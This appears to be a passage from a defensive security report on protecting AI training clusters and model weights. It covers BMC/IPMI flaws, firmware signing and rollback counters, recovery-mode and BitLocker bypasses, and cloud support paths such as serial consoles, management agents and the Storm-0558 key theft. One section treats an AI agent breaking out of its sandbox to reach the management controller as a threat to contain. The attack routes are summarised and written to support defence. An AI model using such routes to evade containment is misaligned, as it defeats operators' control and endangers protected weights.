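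TechSpot's coverage of the runZero research puts the number of controllers with the 2013 flaw at up to 75,000, three times the number on Moore's slides. runZero's *Lights Out*, the advance summary of the talk, says that three in four public IPMI hosts disclose the data, but it describes a sample of just over 15,000 exposed BMCs. The slides are the better source because they give the population behind each count.

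Moore also reported 123 confirmed vulnerabilities, which his team grouped into 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. The team's work covered 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used language models, which took 38 billion tokens in one month. Manufacturers should probably expect others to use language models to find flaws too. Most of the flaws had no patch when Kerner wrote in August. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names the affected products, including iLO, iDRAC, MegaRAC and the open-source OpenBMC, but omits technical details until each vendor has had time to respond. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI. Some NVIDIA systems use firmware derived from OpenBMC, so operators of AI clusters should check whether the fixes for these flaws apply to them.

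### Many identical controllers on one network

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 1,250 servers and at least as many BMCs. The BMCs probably came from one manufacturer in a few deliveries, run the same firmware and are on the same management network. If every controller can contact every other, a problem could spread between any of about 780,000 pairs. A flaw in one controller is usually present in all of them, as is a password copied into the installation script.

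Eclypsium describes the worst outcome for availability, in which an attacker forces thousands of servers to restart continuously and staff have to go to the machines to stop it, which would ruin a training run. The risk to model weights is less visible, since weights on an unencrypted drive depend on the controller's security as well as the operating system's. Companies that rent servers had a further concern after the 2019 discovery that altered BMC firmware could persist from one cloud customer to the next.

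Uniformity does make updates easier to manage, because an operator with one kind of controller can test one update and install it everywhere instead of following 20 sets of advisories for 20 kinds. The cluster's security still depends on how well the operator does this. Kerner reports that some of the affected devices carried a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware behind a web login that needed no password.

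### A separate, filtered management network

The 2023 NSA and CISA guidance advises putting BMCs on their own VLAN, a virtual network that the switches keep separate from the rest. It also advises operators to limit which machines can contact the controllers and to restrict or block the controllers' internet access. If a controller needs the internet for an update, the firewall should allow only that traffic, and only during the download.

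The firewall should refuse all connections except a short list. Administrators sign in to a gateway, which can reach the controllers. The controllers can send logs to a collector and get the time from a clock server, but they don't normally need to contact each other or the network that carries the workloads. Moore recommends a separate VLAN for each device where possible, because anyone on the same network segment can reach many flaws without logging in. Firewall rules between those VLANs eliminate the 780,000 pairs in the example, leaving 1,250 connections to the gateway, which then needs very strong protection of its own.

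A network diagram may show the BMC on the wrong network. On many servers, the operating system and the BMC share one physical port. Kerner explains that after a configuration reset, the BMC may automatically take an address on whatever network that port uses. A dedicated port avoids this if staff also turn off the shared mode. Operators should then scan their own public addresses to confirm that no BMC responds.

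Blocking UDP port 623 at the edge of the network stops IPMI requests from outside, but leaves Redfish and the controller's web pages reachable through other ports. CISA's *BOD 23-02* (June 2023) is broader, covering management interfaces generally and naming iLO and iDRAC as examples. It requires US federal agencies to take an exposed interface off the public internet or put enforced access control in front of it within 14 days of its discovery. Private AI companies don't have to follow the directive, but 14 days would be a long time to leave a controller near model weights exposed.

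### Credentials that resist guessing

Because the 2013 flaw is part of the IPMI standard, the best fix is to turn IPMI off and use Redfish alone, which is Moore's first recommendation. Redfish also has flaws, including several Moore reported, so it belongs on the isolated network too.

Where IPMI has to stay on, its security depends on the length of the password. Supermicro's factory format allows about 141 trillion passwords. Help Net Security reports an estimate that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, or about 39 billion guesses a second. At that speed, trying every password of 16 random case-sensitive letters and digits would take tens of billions of years. Lava exhausted one of HPE's factory formats in 32 seconds in its laboratory. Supermicro has said it will consider longer passwords for future hardware, and it repeated its advice to change the factory password during setup.

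Many owners do not change the factory password. Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using theirs, at 84 organisations. Only six of the controllers were on the public internet. Of the 694, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for that generation, so their owners had either kept them up to date or bought them late, without changing the password. The total includes almost no recent models, but that may be because his search did not fully cover the password formats HPE uses on newer controllers.

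The NSA and CISA advise giving each administrator a separate account where the hardware supports it. Most BMCs do not connect to a company's central account system, so closing an employee's account there may leave a working BMC login. A cluster operator therefore needs software that sets a different random password on every controller, stores the passwords in a vault and changes them when staff leave. Moore also recommends a unique username, because an attacker normally has to name an account before the controller will send a value derived from that account's password.

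### Signed firmware and an outside check

A BMC should refuse any update without a valid signature from the manufacturer. TechSpot lists Supermicro, H3C and Dell among the vendors with weaknesses in this area, and adds that some controllers can be returned to older firmware with known flaws. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this, because the older firmware is also validly signed. The controller also needs to record the lowest version it will accept and refuse anything older. Recovery from a failed update should apply both checks too, or it becomes a way around them.

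Checking updates does not show what firmware the controller is running now. To show that, a separate root of trust has to measure the firmware when the controller starts and include the result in a report that the controller can't alter. Some servers do this, but the NSA and CISA warn that having a TPM does not guarantee it. They advise placing sensitive workloads on hardware that audits both the controller's firmware and the main processor's. A company buying servers for model weights could require this measurement and have its key store withhold keys from any server whose report lacks it.

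For older machines, the guidance suggests capturing the BMC's firmware on a schedule and inspecting it for unexpected changes. This check is weaker if the capture depends on the controller itself, as iLOBleed's fake upgrade suggests. The agencies also recommend checking for BMC updates monthly or quarterly, since they arrive separately from other updates. An operator may have to ask its suppliers about them directly. When Cloudflare investigated one set of BMC flaws, it found that only some firmware versions on its Quanta servers were vulnerable, so it tested and installed a patch on the affected servers.

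### One-way control between host and controller

The BMC has to control the server, and on many machines the server can also control the BMC, though it rarely needs to. It does this through internal connections like the optional one on the DGX B300, and several manufacturers require no authority beyond administrator rights on the server. runZero describes the result as two-way trust, in which compromising either side compromises the other. The management network is therefore less separate than it looks, because each of these servers has an internal connection into it.

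CVE-2019-6260, a related hardware fault, became public in January 2019. It affected widely used ASPEED controller chips, which shipped with internal bridges that let the server read and write the controller's memory. Firmware can disable the bridges, but Moore notes that manufacturers shipped affected parts for years afterwards.

This part of the record matters most for AI agents. An agent's sandbox should never give it administrator rights on the physical server, but a sandbox can fail, and the operator then wants the damage to stop at that one machine. Running agents in virtual machines with no access to the internal management devices is one barrier. Disabling those devices in the controller's settings is another, and it still works if the virtual machine fails. Moore ranks disabling them second among his recommendations and suggests also blocking the operating system's drivers for them.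 Some monitoring and update tools then stop working from inside the server, so staff have to run them over the management network, but that seems well worth the inconvenience on a machine that runs untrusted code.

A password on the firmware setup screen also makes it harder for someone with a stolen BMC login to turn off Secure Boot, though NVIDIA found a more direct route on the firmware it tested.

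### Monitoring the controllers

Failed logins are a poor warning sign here because an attacker using the 2013 flaw guesses passwords on their own hardware. A successful login from an unusual machine is more informative, as are new accounts, firmware updates, changed start-up settings and remote console sessions that match no maintenance ticket. The controllers should send records of these events to a collector outside the cluster as they happen, because someone who controls a BMC can probably edit its log.

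Sensors that watch only the workload network cannot detect BMC attacks, though Eclypsium makes that claim about network monitoring in general. Switches on the management network can record which machines contact which controllers. If the list of permitted connections is short, almost any other traffic is worth investigating. The NSA and CISA also recommend patching and restricting even unused BMCs, because someone may later connect one by accident.

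### HPE's maintenance switch

A small switch on the motherboard of HPE servers can turn off the security of iLO, the management controller, so that administrators can use it without logging in. HPE describes the switch as emergency access for someone with physical control of the board, in cases such as a forgotten password, administrator accounts that are all locked, or a bad setting that has taken iLO off the network. Without the switch, some of these mistakes could mean replacing the motherboard. Hitachi Vantara's *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security* (2025), a guide to servers that use iLO, covers the switch under physical access security and has a section on the reasons for using it.

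This design is sensible in that it requires someone to open the server, and HPE documents it openly. The server is vulnerable while the switch is on, because iLO may still be reachable over the network and anyone who can reach it would have the technician's rights. Staff should disconnect the management cable first and reconnect it only after they have restored the switch and reviewed the accounts and firmware. The server should have no weights or keys available during the work. Hitachi Vantara's guide also covers a sensor that detects when someone opens the case. An alert from it with no matching repair ticket would be a good reason to take the server out of service.

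## Recovery modes and fallback boot, 2011 to 2026

HPE's switch helps when a server's management settings are wrong. Recovery modes are for machines that won't start at all.

### NIST's guidelines of 2011 and 2018

*BIOS Protection Guidelines*, published by Cooper, Polk and colleagues as NIST SP 800-147 in April 2011, sets rules for replacing the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC's main processor. Malware that rewrites the BIOS can survive a reinstallation of the operating system or leave a PC unable to start. The guidelines therefore require a valid digital signature on every new BIOS, including one installed by a recovery process. The one exception is that a person at the machine may install a replacement without the signature check, because a badly damaged BIOS may be unable to perform it. Manufacturers can also require that person to enter an administrator password or move a jumper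 on the motherboard.

Those rules covered desktops and laptops. NIST extended them to servers in 2014 with Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*. On 4 May 2018, NIST released SP 800-193, which applies to all the firmware in a machine and gives its makers three duties: to protect the firmware, to detect unauthorised changes, and to recover from them. Recovery matters because protection will sometimes fail. Regenscheid's 2017 draft requires that the means of repair survive an attack on the running firmware, so the reserve copy should have its own protection.

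Not every product that follows SP 800-193 does all three. According to the firmware supplier AMI, a "protected" platform may be unable to recover fully, while a "recoverable" one can detect and repair damage without meeting all the protection rules. Only a "resilient" platform has to do all three, so buyers of AI servers should look for that term.

Regenscheid does not count using a remote console as physical presence, nor anything that malware could imitate. This is awkward in a data centre, where staff do most maintenance remotely. The draft lets administrators authorise recovery remotely with credentials instead, but recovery is then only as secure as those credentials.

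Automatic recovery is much faster than manual repair after an attack on thousands of machines, but it may reinstall the same version that the attacker has just exploited, leaving the machines open to the same attack. It may also overwrite the evidence, so Regenscheid recommends saving the damaged firmware first where practical.

### Flaws in read-only start-up code

Designers often put a chip's last-resort recovery mode in read-only memory, where nothing can corrupt it. Regenscheid points out that nobody can fix its bugs there either. Two discoveries in 2018 and 2019 showed how serious such unfixable bugs could be.

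On 24 April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the USB recovery mode of NVIDIA's Tegra processors. The start-up code could accept more data than it had room for. Someone with physical access to the device could use this to bypass secure boot and run unsigned software. According to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242*, the flaw affected some Tegra chips released before 2016. The best-known product with an affected chip was Nintendo's Switch console. NVIDIA could correct the code in new chips but not in those it had already sold.

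Cisco had put the same processor in some of its Webex video-conferencing equipment. In June 2018, it released a software update that permanently disabled the recovery mode, even if the owner later reinstalls older software (Cisco, 2018). Calling such flaws "unpatchable" is therefore slightly too strong, since a manufacturer that can't repair the code may still be able to stop anyone from running it. Owners lose a way to repair the device, which seems acceptable for meeting-room equipment but would be a harder decision for a rack of expensive servers.

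In September 2019, a researcher who uses the name axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the read-only USB recovery code of Apple chips from the A5 to the A11. Hundreds of millions of phones had these chips, from the iPhone 4S of 2011 to the iPhone X of 2017. An attacker with the phone and a cable could take control of its start-up process, but lost that control when the phone restarted. checkm8 also did not by itself decrypt the owner's files, because the keys depended partly on the passcode and on a separate security processor. The encryption therefore still gave some protection, which is an exception to the rule that whoever controls a lower layer controls everything above it.

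NVIDIA disclosed another recovery-mode flaw in February 2025, this time in Jetson and IGX Orin, two lines of small computers that run AI models in robots and industrial equipment. Someone with physical access could load untrusted code, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025), which recorded no exploitation at the time. This flaw was in updatable firmware, and heise online's *AI platforms* reported that fixes were available. A company that ships its model on such a device gives every customer physical access to the weights, so the device's recovery mode needs as much attention as the software that runs the model.

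### Ransomware in safe mode

Windows safe mode starts the computer with a minimal set of drivers and services so that the owner can remove a faulty one. Many security products were not in that set. In December 2019, the security company Sophos described Snatch, ransomware that restarted machines in safe mode and encrypted their files while the security software wasn't running. Other groups, including REvil and AvosLocker, adopted the method in 2021.

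The attackers were already inside with administrator rights when they used safe mode to remove a defence that might have stopped them. Windows let a program with those rights choose how the machine would next start, without anyone at the keyboard confirming it.

Operators of AI agents could have the same gap on Linux servers. If the software that monitors the agents loads only during a normal start, a server in rescue mode shouldn't run agents. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the scheduler send a server no work until it receives a signal from that server's monitor.

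### Windows recovery and encrypted disks

BitLocker is the disk encryption built into Windows. On many PCs, the TPM supplies the key automatically if start-up looks normal. The Windows Recovery Environment (WinRE) is a small repair system that starts when Windows fails. It has to start from outside the encrypted disk, yet it often needs to repair files on it. Windows therefore gives WinRE access that an unknown system would not get.

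Two Microsoft researchers, Netanel Ben Simon and Alon Leviev, found four ways to abuse that trust, all of which needed physical access. The weaknesses were in how WinRE and the start-up software handled supporting files and settings, not in the encryption itself. Microsoft fixed the flaws in July 2025, as iTnews reported in *"BitUnlocker" full-volume encryption bypass found by Microsoft researchers*, and Leviev (2025) published the details in August in *BitUnlocker*.

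In May 2026, researchers at the French security company Intrinsec got around the fixes, again through WinRE, according to heise online's *Attack bypasses BitLocker using Windows Recovery Environment*. That month, Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team warned of a downgrade attack that worked quickly on fully patched Windows 11 machines. Its notice, *New "BitUnlocker" attack targeting BitLocker encryption on Windows 11 discovered*, traces the attack to one of the four flaws from 2025. The two reports probably describe the same work.

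A separate flaw, YellowKey, became public on 12 May 2026. LevelBlue's *From WinRE to SYSTEM* lists it as CVE-2026-45585. It let someone with physical access bypass BitLocker on Windows 11 and recent versions of Windows Server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the anonymous researcher who published it, known as Chaotic Eclipse, compared it to a backdoor because the fault exists only in WinRE. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that it worked, according to TechRadar's *This worrying Microsoft BitLocker backdoor can grant full access*.

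Microsoft patched YellowKey in June. *Windows 11's June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (Okemwa, 2026) goes further than the researcher's comparison by calling the fault intentional. A fault that exists only in repair software is weak evidence of intent, because a leftover from maintenance or testing would look much the same, as with the ProASIC3's factory test function.

Chaotic Eclipse published another supposed bypass, GreatXML, in June, but there are good reasons to doubt it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Disclose New GreatXML Vulnerability That May Bypass BitLocker Protections* passed on the warning. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann could not reproduce the bypass on three versions of Windows 11, according to iThome's *研究人員揭露BitLocker零時差漏洞GreatXML*. He also argued that it needs administrator rights, and an attacker who has those can turn BitLocker off.

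Even without GreatXML, people repeatedly broke or bypassed the same recovery environment's protection within a year. AI clusters mostly run Linux, so these flaws matter to AI companies mainly because of staff laptops, which may hold credentials for the systems that store weights. But on Windows or any other operating system, a repair system that can open an encrypted disk without requiring a key is a potential way around the encryption.

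### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 is a good argument against organisations disabling recovery modes wherever they can. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the affected machines included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

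CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing every time they started, before they could receive the correction. Staff had to start many of them in safe mode or WinRE and delete the faulty file by hand. Where BitLocker protected the disk, they also needed that machine's 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed.

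If the same thing happened to a cluster of 1,250 servers and each took 15 minutes to repair, one technician would need about 312 hours, and ten would need most of a working week. Without any recovery mode, they might have to remove the drives or reprogram the machines.

Microsoft's main response was quick machine recovery, a feature announced in November 2024 that automates the repair. When a PC repeatedly fails to start, it can enter WinRE, connect to the internet and install a fix from Microsoft. The feature reached Windows 11 in 2025. Microsoft turned it on by default for home users and initially left the choice to administrators in most organisations.

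Microsoft also told the security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates in stages and watch for failures. It began testing a way for their products to run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that a fault in one would be less likely to crash the machine. The staged releases may help most, because they let companies stop a bad update after it has reached only a few machines.

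Quick machine recovery would have saved a great deal of work in 2024, but it also lets WinRE, which researchers repeatedly broke in 2025 and 2026, connect to a network and change the installed system without anyone present. It is probably still worth the risk for ordinary office PCs. An operator guarding model weights has a safer option for most servers, which is to keep nothing irreplaceable on them. A failed server can then erase its disk and install a fresh, signed image without the old disk key.

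### Signed recovery images

Recovery should be at least as secure as a normal start. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from the data-centre hardware group Open Compute Project, requires every recovery path to check signatures on the code it loads. A failed check must not leave the device permanently unusable. The device should log each failure and keep trying its other permitted sources, such as a reserve copy or an external connection. Kelly also forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys or recovery keys, which would be as attractive to thieves as the signing keys for authenticated debug.

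EDK II, an open-source project that many PC makers build on, already includes a recovery process that verifies firmware against a database of trusted signatures, as *Signed Recovery* describes. *Asset*, a related threat model, treats switching a machine into recovery mode as a threat in itself, so designers should assume that attackers can trigger recovery at any time.

A signature on the recovery software isn't enough if that software then trusts unsigned files. WinRE was genuine Microsoft software in the 2025 attacks. The recovery system should also verify its settings and supporting files, or treat them as hostile input. Regenscheid's draft similarly requires firmware to treat whatever it receives from the operating system as untrusted.

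### A version counter with numbers

A signature check alone lets someone reinstall an old version with a known flaw, and some BMCs allow this. Cooper and colleagues suggested accepting a new BIOS only if its version number is higher than the installed version's. This is simple, but a damaged machine may no longer have a reliable record of which version it was running.

Kelly describes a stronger method, which records the lowest acceptable version as a counter in one-time programmable memory, where a chip's lifecycle state is also kept. Bits in this memory can't change from 1 back to 0, so each step sets one more bit. The counter's value is the number of 1s, so one byte allows eight steps. Ordinary binary wouldn't work because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) clears a bit.

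Here *c* is the counter's value and *v* is the security version in an image's signed header. The start-up code runs an image only if its signature is valid and *v* ≥ *c*. If *v* = *c* + 1 and the header specifies an increase, the start-up code raises *c* by one.

Suppose a device is on version 2, someone finds a flaw, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 3. A careful update goes like this:

| Step | Normal image | Recovery image | Counter | Would version 2 still start? |
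|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 2 | 00000011 (2) | Yes |
| Install and test the new recovery image | 2 | 3 | 00000011 (2) | Yes |
| Install the new normal image | 3 | 3 | 00000011 (2) | Yes |
| Run a signed image that raises the counter | 3 | 3 | 00000111 (3) | No |

The device runs the fixed software from the third row onward, but until the fourth row an attacker can still reinstall version 2. The downgrade attack of May 2026 exploited this kind of gap in Windows machines, which had the fix but still accepted older software.

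Raising the counter too early can also disable recovery. If the recovery image is still version 2 when *c* reaches 3, the device will refuse it, and nobody may notice until the normal image fails and there is nothing left to start. Exempting recovery from the check would avoid this but would let an attacker run version 2 by forcing a recovery. Kelly allows a separate counter for recovery firmware, which is safer as long as somebody remembers to raise both.

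Microsoft has faced this choice with Windows. In 2023, after an earlier secure boot bypass, it began offering owners a way to block older start-up software. It made the block optional at first and warned that it would stop old recovery disks from working. The caution was understandable, but it left many patched machines in the third row.

Kelly lets the counter rise by only one step at a time. This stops a single mistaken image from using up the whole byte, but a server that has spent a year in storage may have to install several updates in order. The manufacturer also has to limit how often it raises *v*. If *v* rises twice a year, eight bits last four years, and a server with a six-year life needs at least 12. If *v* rose with every monthly release, the byte would last eight months.

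It therefore makes sense to raise *v* only for security fixes. Releases 3.1 and 3.2 can both have *v* = 3, so an operator whose servers crash on 3.2 can return to 3.1. Cooper and colleagues' simple comparison would block that return unless the organisation specially authorised it. The CrowdStrike outage shows why it is useful to be able to reverse a bad release quickly.

The guidelines differ on how strictly they require this protection during recovery. Regenscheid's draft says a recovery process "should" guard against weak old versions, while Kelly requires a rollback defence. Buyers should ask for rollback protection explicitly, and ask whether it covers the recovery image.

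### Withholding the disk key

Many of these attacks would not reach any data if the machine never released the disk key in recovery mode. Owners of Windows laptops usually get closer to this by setting a PIN that they enter before start-up. Without the PIN, the TPM does not release the key, so a thief who starts WinRE should find the disk locked.

A short PIN's security depends on the TPM limiting wrong guesses. Windows normally allows 32 failures and then about one more guess every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. *Windows Hello and BitLocker PIN Lockout Bypass* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in November 2026 researchers with physical access to some PCs bypassed these lockouts. A PIN is still worth using, preferably a long one with letters, but a stolen laptop's credentials need cancelling whether or not it had a PIN.

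Typing a PIN into each of 1,250 servers is impractical, so a cluster can keep its disk keys in a remote store that releases them only after attestation. The recovery system should produce a different measurement from the normal one, and the store should then withhold the keys. If an engineer needs to read the old disk, a second person can approve a key for that one server for a limited time. The store has to stay available in an outage, so it can't depend on the servers it unlocks. In 2024, several organisations couldn't get their BitLocker keys because the keys were stored on servers that were locked too.

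### Security tools in reduced modes

To counter the safe-mode ransomware, some vendors have made their security software load in every mode. This can make machines harder to repair when the security software itself is faulty. In July 2024, staff could repair machines in safe mode because CrowdStrike's faulty software did not crash them there. If it had loaded as usual, staff would have lost one of their two main ways to repair the machines.

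The best compromise is probably to load a small part of the security product in safe mode, one that blocks mass changes to files but doesn't receive the frequent content updates that caused the 2024 crash. A separate recovery environment can then run without third-party security software, provided the disk stays locked until someone supplies a key. Staff could still remove a broken security tool, but ransomware could not use the same route to reach the files.

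Monitoring can reduce some of the remaining risk. Changes to a machine's next start-up mode are rare enough to justify an alert, which the machine should send to another system before it restarts. On a server that runs agents, the operator can require a maintenance ticket for any start in rescue mode and keep the workload network disconnected until the normal system is running again.

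## Support and emergency access in the cloud, 2019 to 2026

A company that rents its servers controls few of their debug ports, BMCs and recovery modes. The cloud provider's staff replace the parts, install the firmware and run the management network, usually out of the customer's sight. Renting also adds maintenance paths that exist only in the cloud. Most are software, so anyone with the right credentials can use them from almost anywhere.

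### How a cloud is administered

Customers manage what they rent in a cloud through its control plane, the services that create, change and delete machines, disks, networks and permissions. When an engineer requests a server through a web page or programming interface, the provider's identity system checks who they are and what they may do, and the control plane then sets up the server. A control-plane administrator can act on everything the customer rents, and can usually copy a machine's disk without logging in to the machine.

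Some tasks have to happen inside a customer's virtual machine, such as collecting logs, applying updates or resetting a forgotten password. For these, providers install a management agent, an ordinary program (not an AI agent) with high privileges.

Engineers can't use the management agent if the virtual machine has stopped responding. They then use a serial console, a text connection that works like a cable plugged into the machine, or rescue tools that attach the broken machine's disk to a working machine. If these tools automatically supply the disk's encryption key, anyone who can use them can also read the disk.

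A cloud provider's support staff have their own access, because some faults are in parts of the system that customers can't see. Customers also keep emergency accounts in case their normal sign-in fails. Microsoft advises Azure customers to have at least two of these accounts, exempt them from some of the sign-in rules that could lock everyone out, and raise an alert whenever someone uses one.

### Firmware that stayed on rented servers

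A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine that one customer rents at a time. In 2018 researchers at Eclypsium rented one from IBM's cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC) and gave it back. They then rented the same machine from a different account and found the change still there. IBM's cleaning process had deleted an administrator account they had added, but it had not replaced the firmware, cleared the controller's logs or changed its root password.

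Eclypsium reported this to IBM in September 2018 and published it on 26 February 2019, a day after IBM announced a fix. Barth reported in *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* that IBM said it would reinstall factory firmware on every controller before the next customer received the server, even if the controller already reported the current version. IBM rated the flaw as low severity, partly because a BMC has little processing power and memory, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium has the better argument about the possible damage, because even a slow BMC can change what the server starts. But IBM found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

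Eclypsium tested only IBM, but its vice-president of engineering told Data Center Knowledge that the same thing could happen at any provider. The server came from Supermicro, which supplied many providers.

iLOBleed later faked firmware upgrades, which showed that IBM was right to ignore the version each controller reported. If a reinstallation depends on the old firmware, that firmware could fake it too, so a provider needs a separate component that can write the firmware.

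### A management agent that customers didn't know about

In September 2021 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed four flaws in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), an open-source management agent that Microsoft sponsors. Azure installed OMI on a customer's Linux machines when the customer turned on certain services, such as log collection. According to Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021), most customers had never heard of OMI, and over 65% of a small sample of them were at risk without knowing it.

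The worst flaw let someone on the network run commands with full privileges without logging in. According to Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021), it affected only customers who used one of a few products that manage Linux machines remotely. The other three flaws let a user who was already on the machine gain full control, and they affected many more services. Those three would have been the greater worry for a company running AI agents, because a sandboxed agent is already on the machine, running code with low privileges.

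Microsoft released fixed software on 14 September, but a day later Azure was still installing the vulnerable version on new machines, according to Wiz. By 17 September the operators of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, were trying to exploit the remote flaw, SecurityWeek reported. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Azure users will have to patch these worrying security flaws themselves* listed six affected services that Microsoft would update at that point and seven that it left to customers. Microsoft then extended its automatic updates and had completed most of them by the end of the month, but customers still had to update copies on their own premises.

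The main problem was the division of responsibility. Microsoft chose to install the software, but for several days customers had to find and repair a program they hadn't knowingly installed. Wiz says Amazon's and Google's clouds have similar agents, so customers of any provider should list the programs with full privileges on their machines and find out who updates each one.

### Serial consoles and stolen administrator accounts

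In 2022 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, identified a criminal group it calls UNC3944, which overlaps with Scattered Spider. Mandiant first described the group's use of Azure's serial console on 16 May 2023. The attackers had stolen administrators' credentials, often with the help of SIM swapping (taking over a victim's phone number). According to SC Media's *Threat actor bypasses detection, protections in Microsoft Azure Serial Console*, they used the console to get full administrative access to virtual machines while avoiding many of the usual detection methods. Wiz's *SIM swapping to serial port abuse* (2023) adds that they installed third-party remote management software.

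The console worked as designed, so there was no flaw to patch. The victims weren't monitoring it. Many companies watch the network connections into their servers, but a serial console doesn't use those connections.

In September, Mandiant's *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023) reported that the group had used serial consoles multiple times. It also described the criminals calling help desks, pretending to be employees and asking for new passwords or login codes. The callers could answer questions about usernames and employee numbers, so Mandiant advises help desks to compare the caller's face with a photograph on file during a video call. It also recommends allowing access to Azure's administration pages only from trusted networks or approved devices.

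Companies can also turn the console off. AWS keeps its version off until an administrator enables it for the account, which is a sensible default as long as someone has already decided who can enable it in an emergency.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 it got into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts around the world. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

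The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone signs in to a cloud service, the identity system issues a token, which other services accept in place of a password, and signs it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can therefore issue tokens in other people's names.

Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it should not have worked for business mail. The mail system's developers had assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of key had signed a token, but the library checked only that the signature was valid.

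The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, before Microsoft did. The department paid for a premium log of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity in that log. Few of the other victims had the log, and Microsoft couldn't give them the records afterwards because it had never collected them.

#### Microsoft's two accounts of the key

In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* said that the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory saved to help engineers diagnose the failure, had contained the key. It said that staff had then moved the dump, as part of routine maintenance, to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, where Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft corrected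 this explanation on 12 March 2024.

| Point | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key in a crash dump | A dump contained the key | Microsoft has found no dump containing the key |
| The software timing error | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether the dump could leave the secure environment |
| Moving dumps out for debugging | Standard practice | Not prohibited at the time, so it could have happened |
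| How the group got the key | Probably from the dump, through the engineer's account | Still probably from the debugging environment, through the engineer's account, after an operational error |

Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that the September version was wrong, but did not correct the page until much later, after repeated questions. The board rejected Microsoft's view that the errors were "not material", because customers had used the explanation to judge whether the vulnerability had been fixed.

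The debugging route is still plausible. Storm-0558 compromised an engineer's account in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems while it had access. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting that intrusion with the theft of the key, and the logs that might have shown whether they were connected no longer exist. According to the board, Microsoft had concluded that the crash-dump theory was no more probable than others. It had listed 46 hypotheses, including a malicious insider and a secret quantum computer, and was still investigating them nine months later.

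This case shows that a company with strict rules for its staff could not rule out a leak through its diagnostic files. It does not prove that a crash dump leaked a key, although people often cite it as proof. Microsoft's controls on its production systems included background checks, dedicated accounts, secure workstations, hardware login tokens and temporary permissions, all of which limit who gets in. A dump that someone takes out for debugging may contain the same secrets as the production system and have much less protection in its new location. Microsoft now prohibits removing such files from production.

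#### The board's finding

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It could judge the intrusion preventable without knowing how the attackers obtained the key, because several other controls would have stopped the attack or limited the damage.

The most instructive is key rotation, the practice of regularly replacing old keys with new ones. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts but still did it by hand for consumer accounts. In 2021, after a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, a month before the crash described in its first explanation, but the key still worked in 2023, and Microsoft had received no alert about its age.

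The decision probably looked reasonable to the people who had just been through the outage. They removed an immediate risk to the service and accepted an unseen risk of theft. Automatic rotation would have reduced both risks, but nobody had finished building it.

The board compared Microsoft with Google, Amazon and Oracle. Google, for example, records each token it issues where possible, so it can reject a token it never issued, even if the signature is valid. These companies compete with Microsoft and described their own systems to the board, so the comparison may be biased in their favor. Still, at least one large provider was already using each of the controls the board recommended.

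Nobody has publicly established how or when Storm-0558 got the key, or whether it took others. The board could not determine when the intrusion began because Microsoft usually kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so that panel will not answer these questions. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Robert Joyce, who served on the board, credits Microsoft with significant work on its security. By April 2025 the company said it had moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines, so a copy of a machine's memory taken from outside it should not contain a readable key.

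### Internal tokens that opened any customer's account

In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the identity system for Microsoft's cloud, that could have been worse than the stolen key. Each customer has its own section of Entra ID, called a tenant. Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token when they needed to act for a user while communicating with each other. One old programming interface failed to check that such a token came from the same tenant as the data it was used to access. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that he could have taken control of nearly any Entra tenant in the world.

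The tokens lacked most of the usual safeguards. Microsoft didn't log their creation and couldn't revoke them during the 24 hours they lasted. They also bypassed the sign-in rules that customers set, and no other customer setting would have helped. Reading data through the old interface left no record in the victim's tenant. That data included device details and any BitLocker recovery keys stored there, so a company could have lost the keys to its laptops even if it had followed all the usual advice about protecting them.

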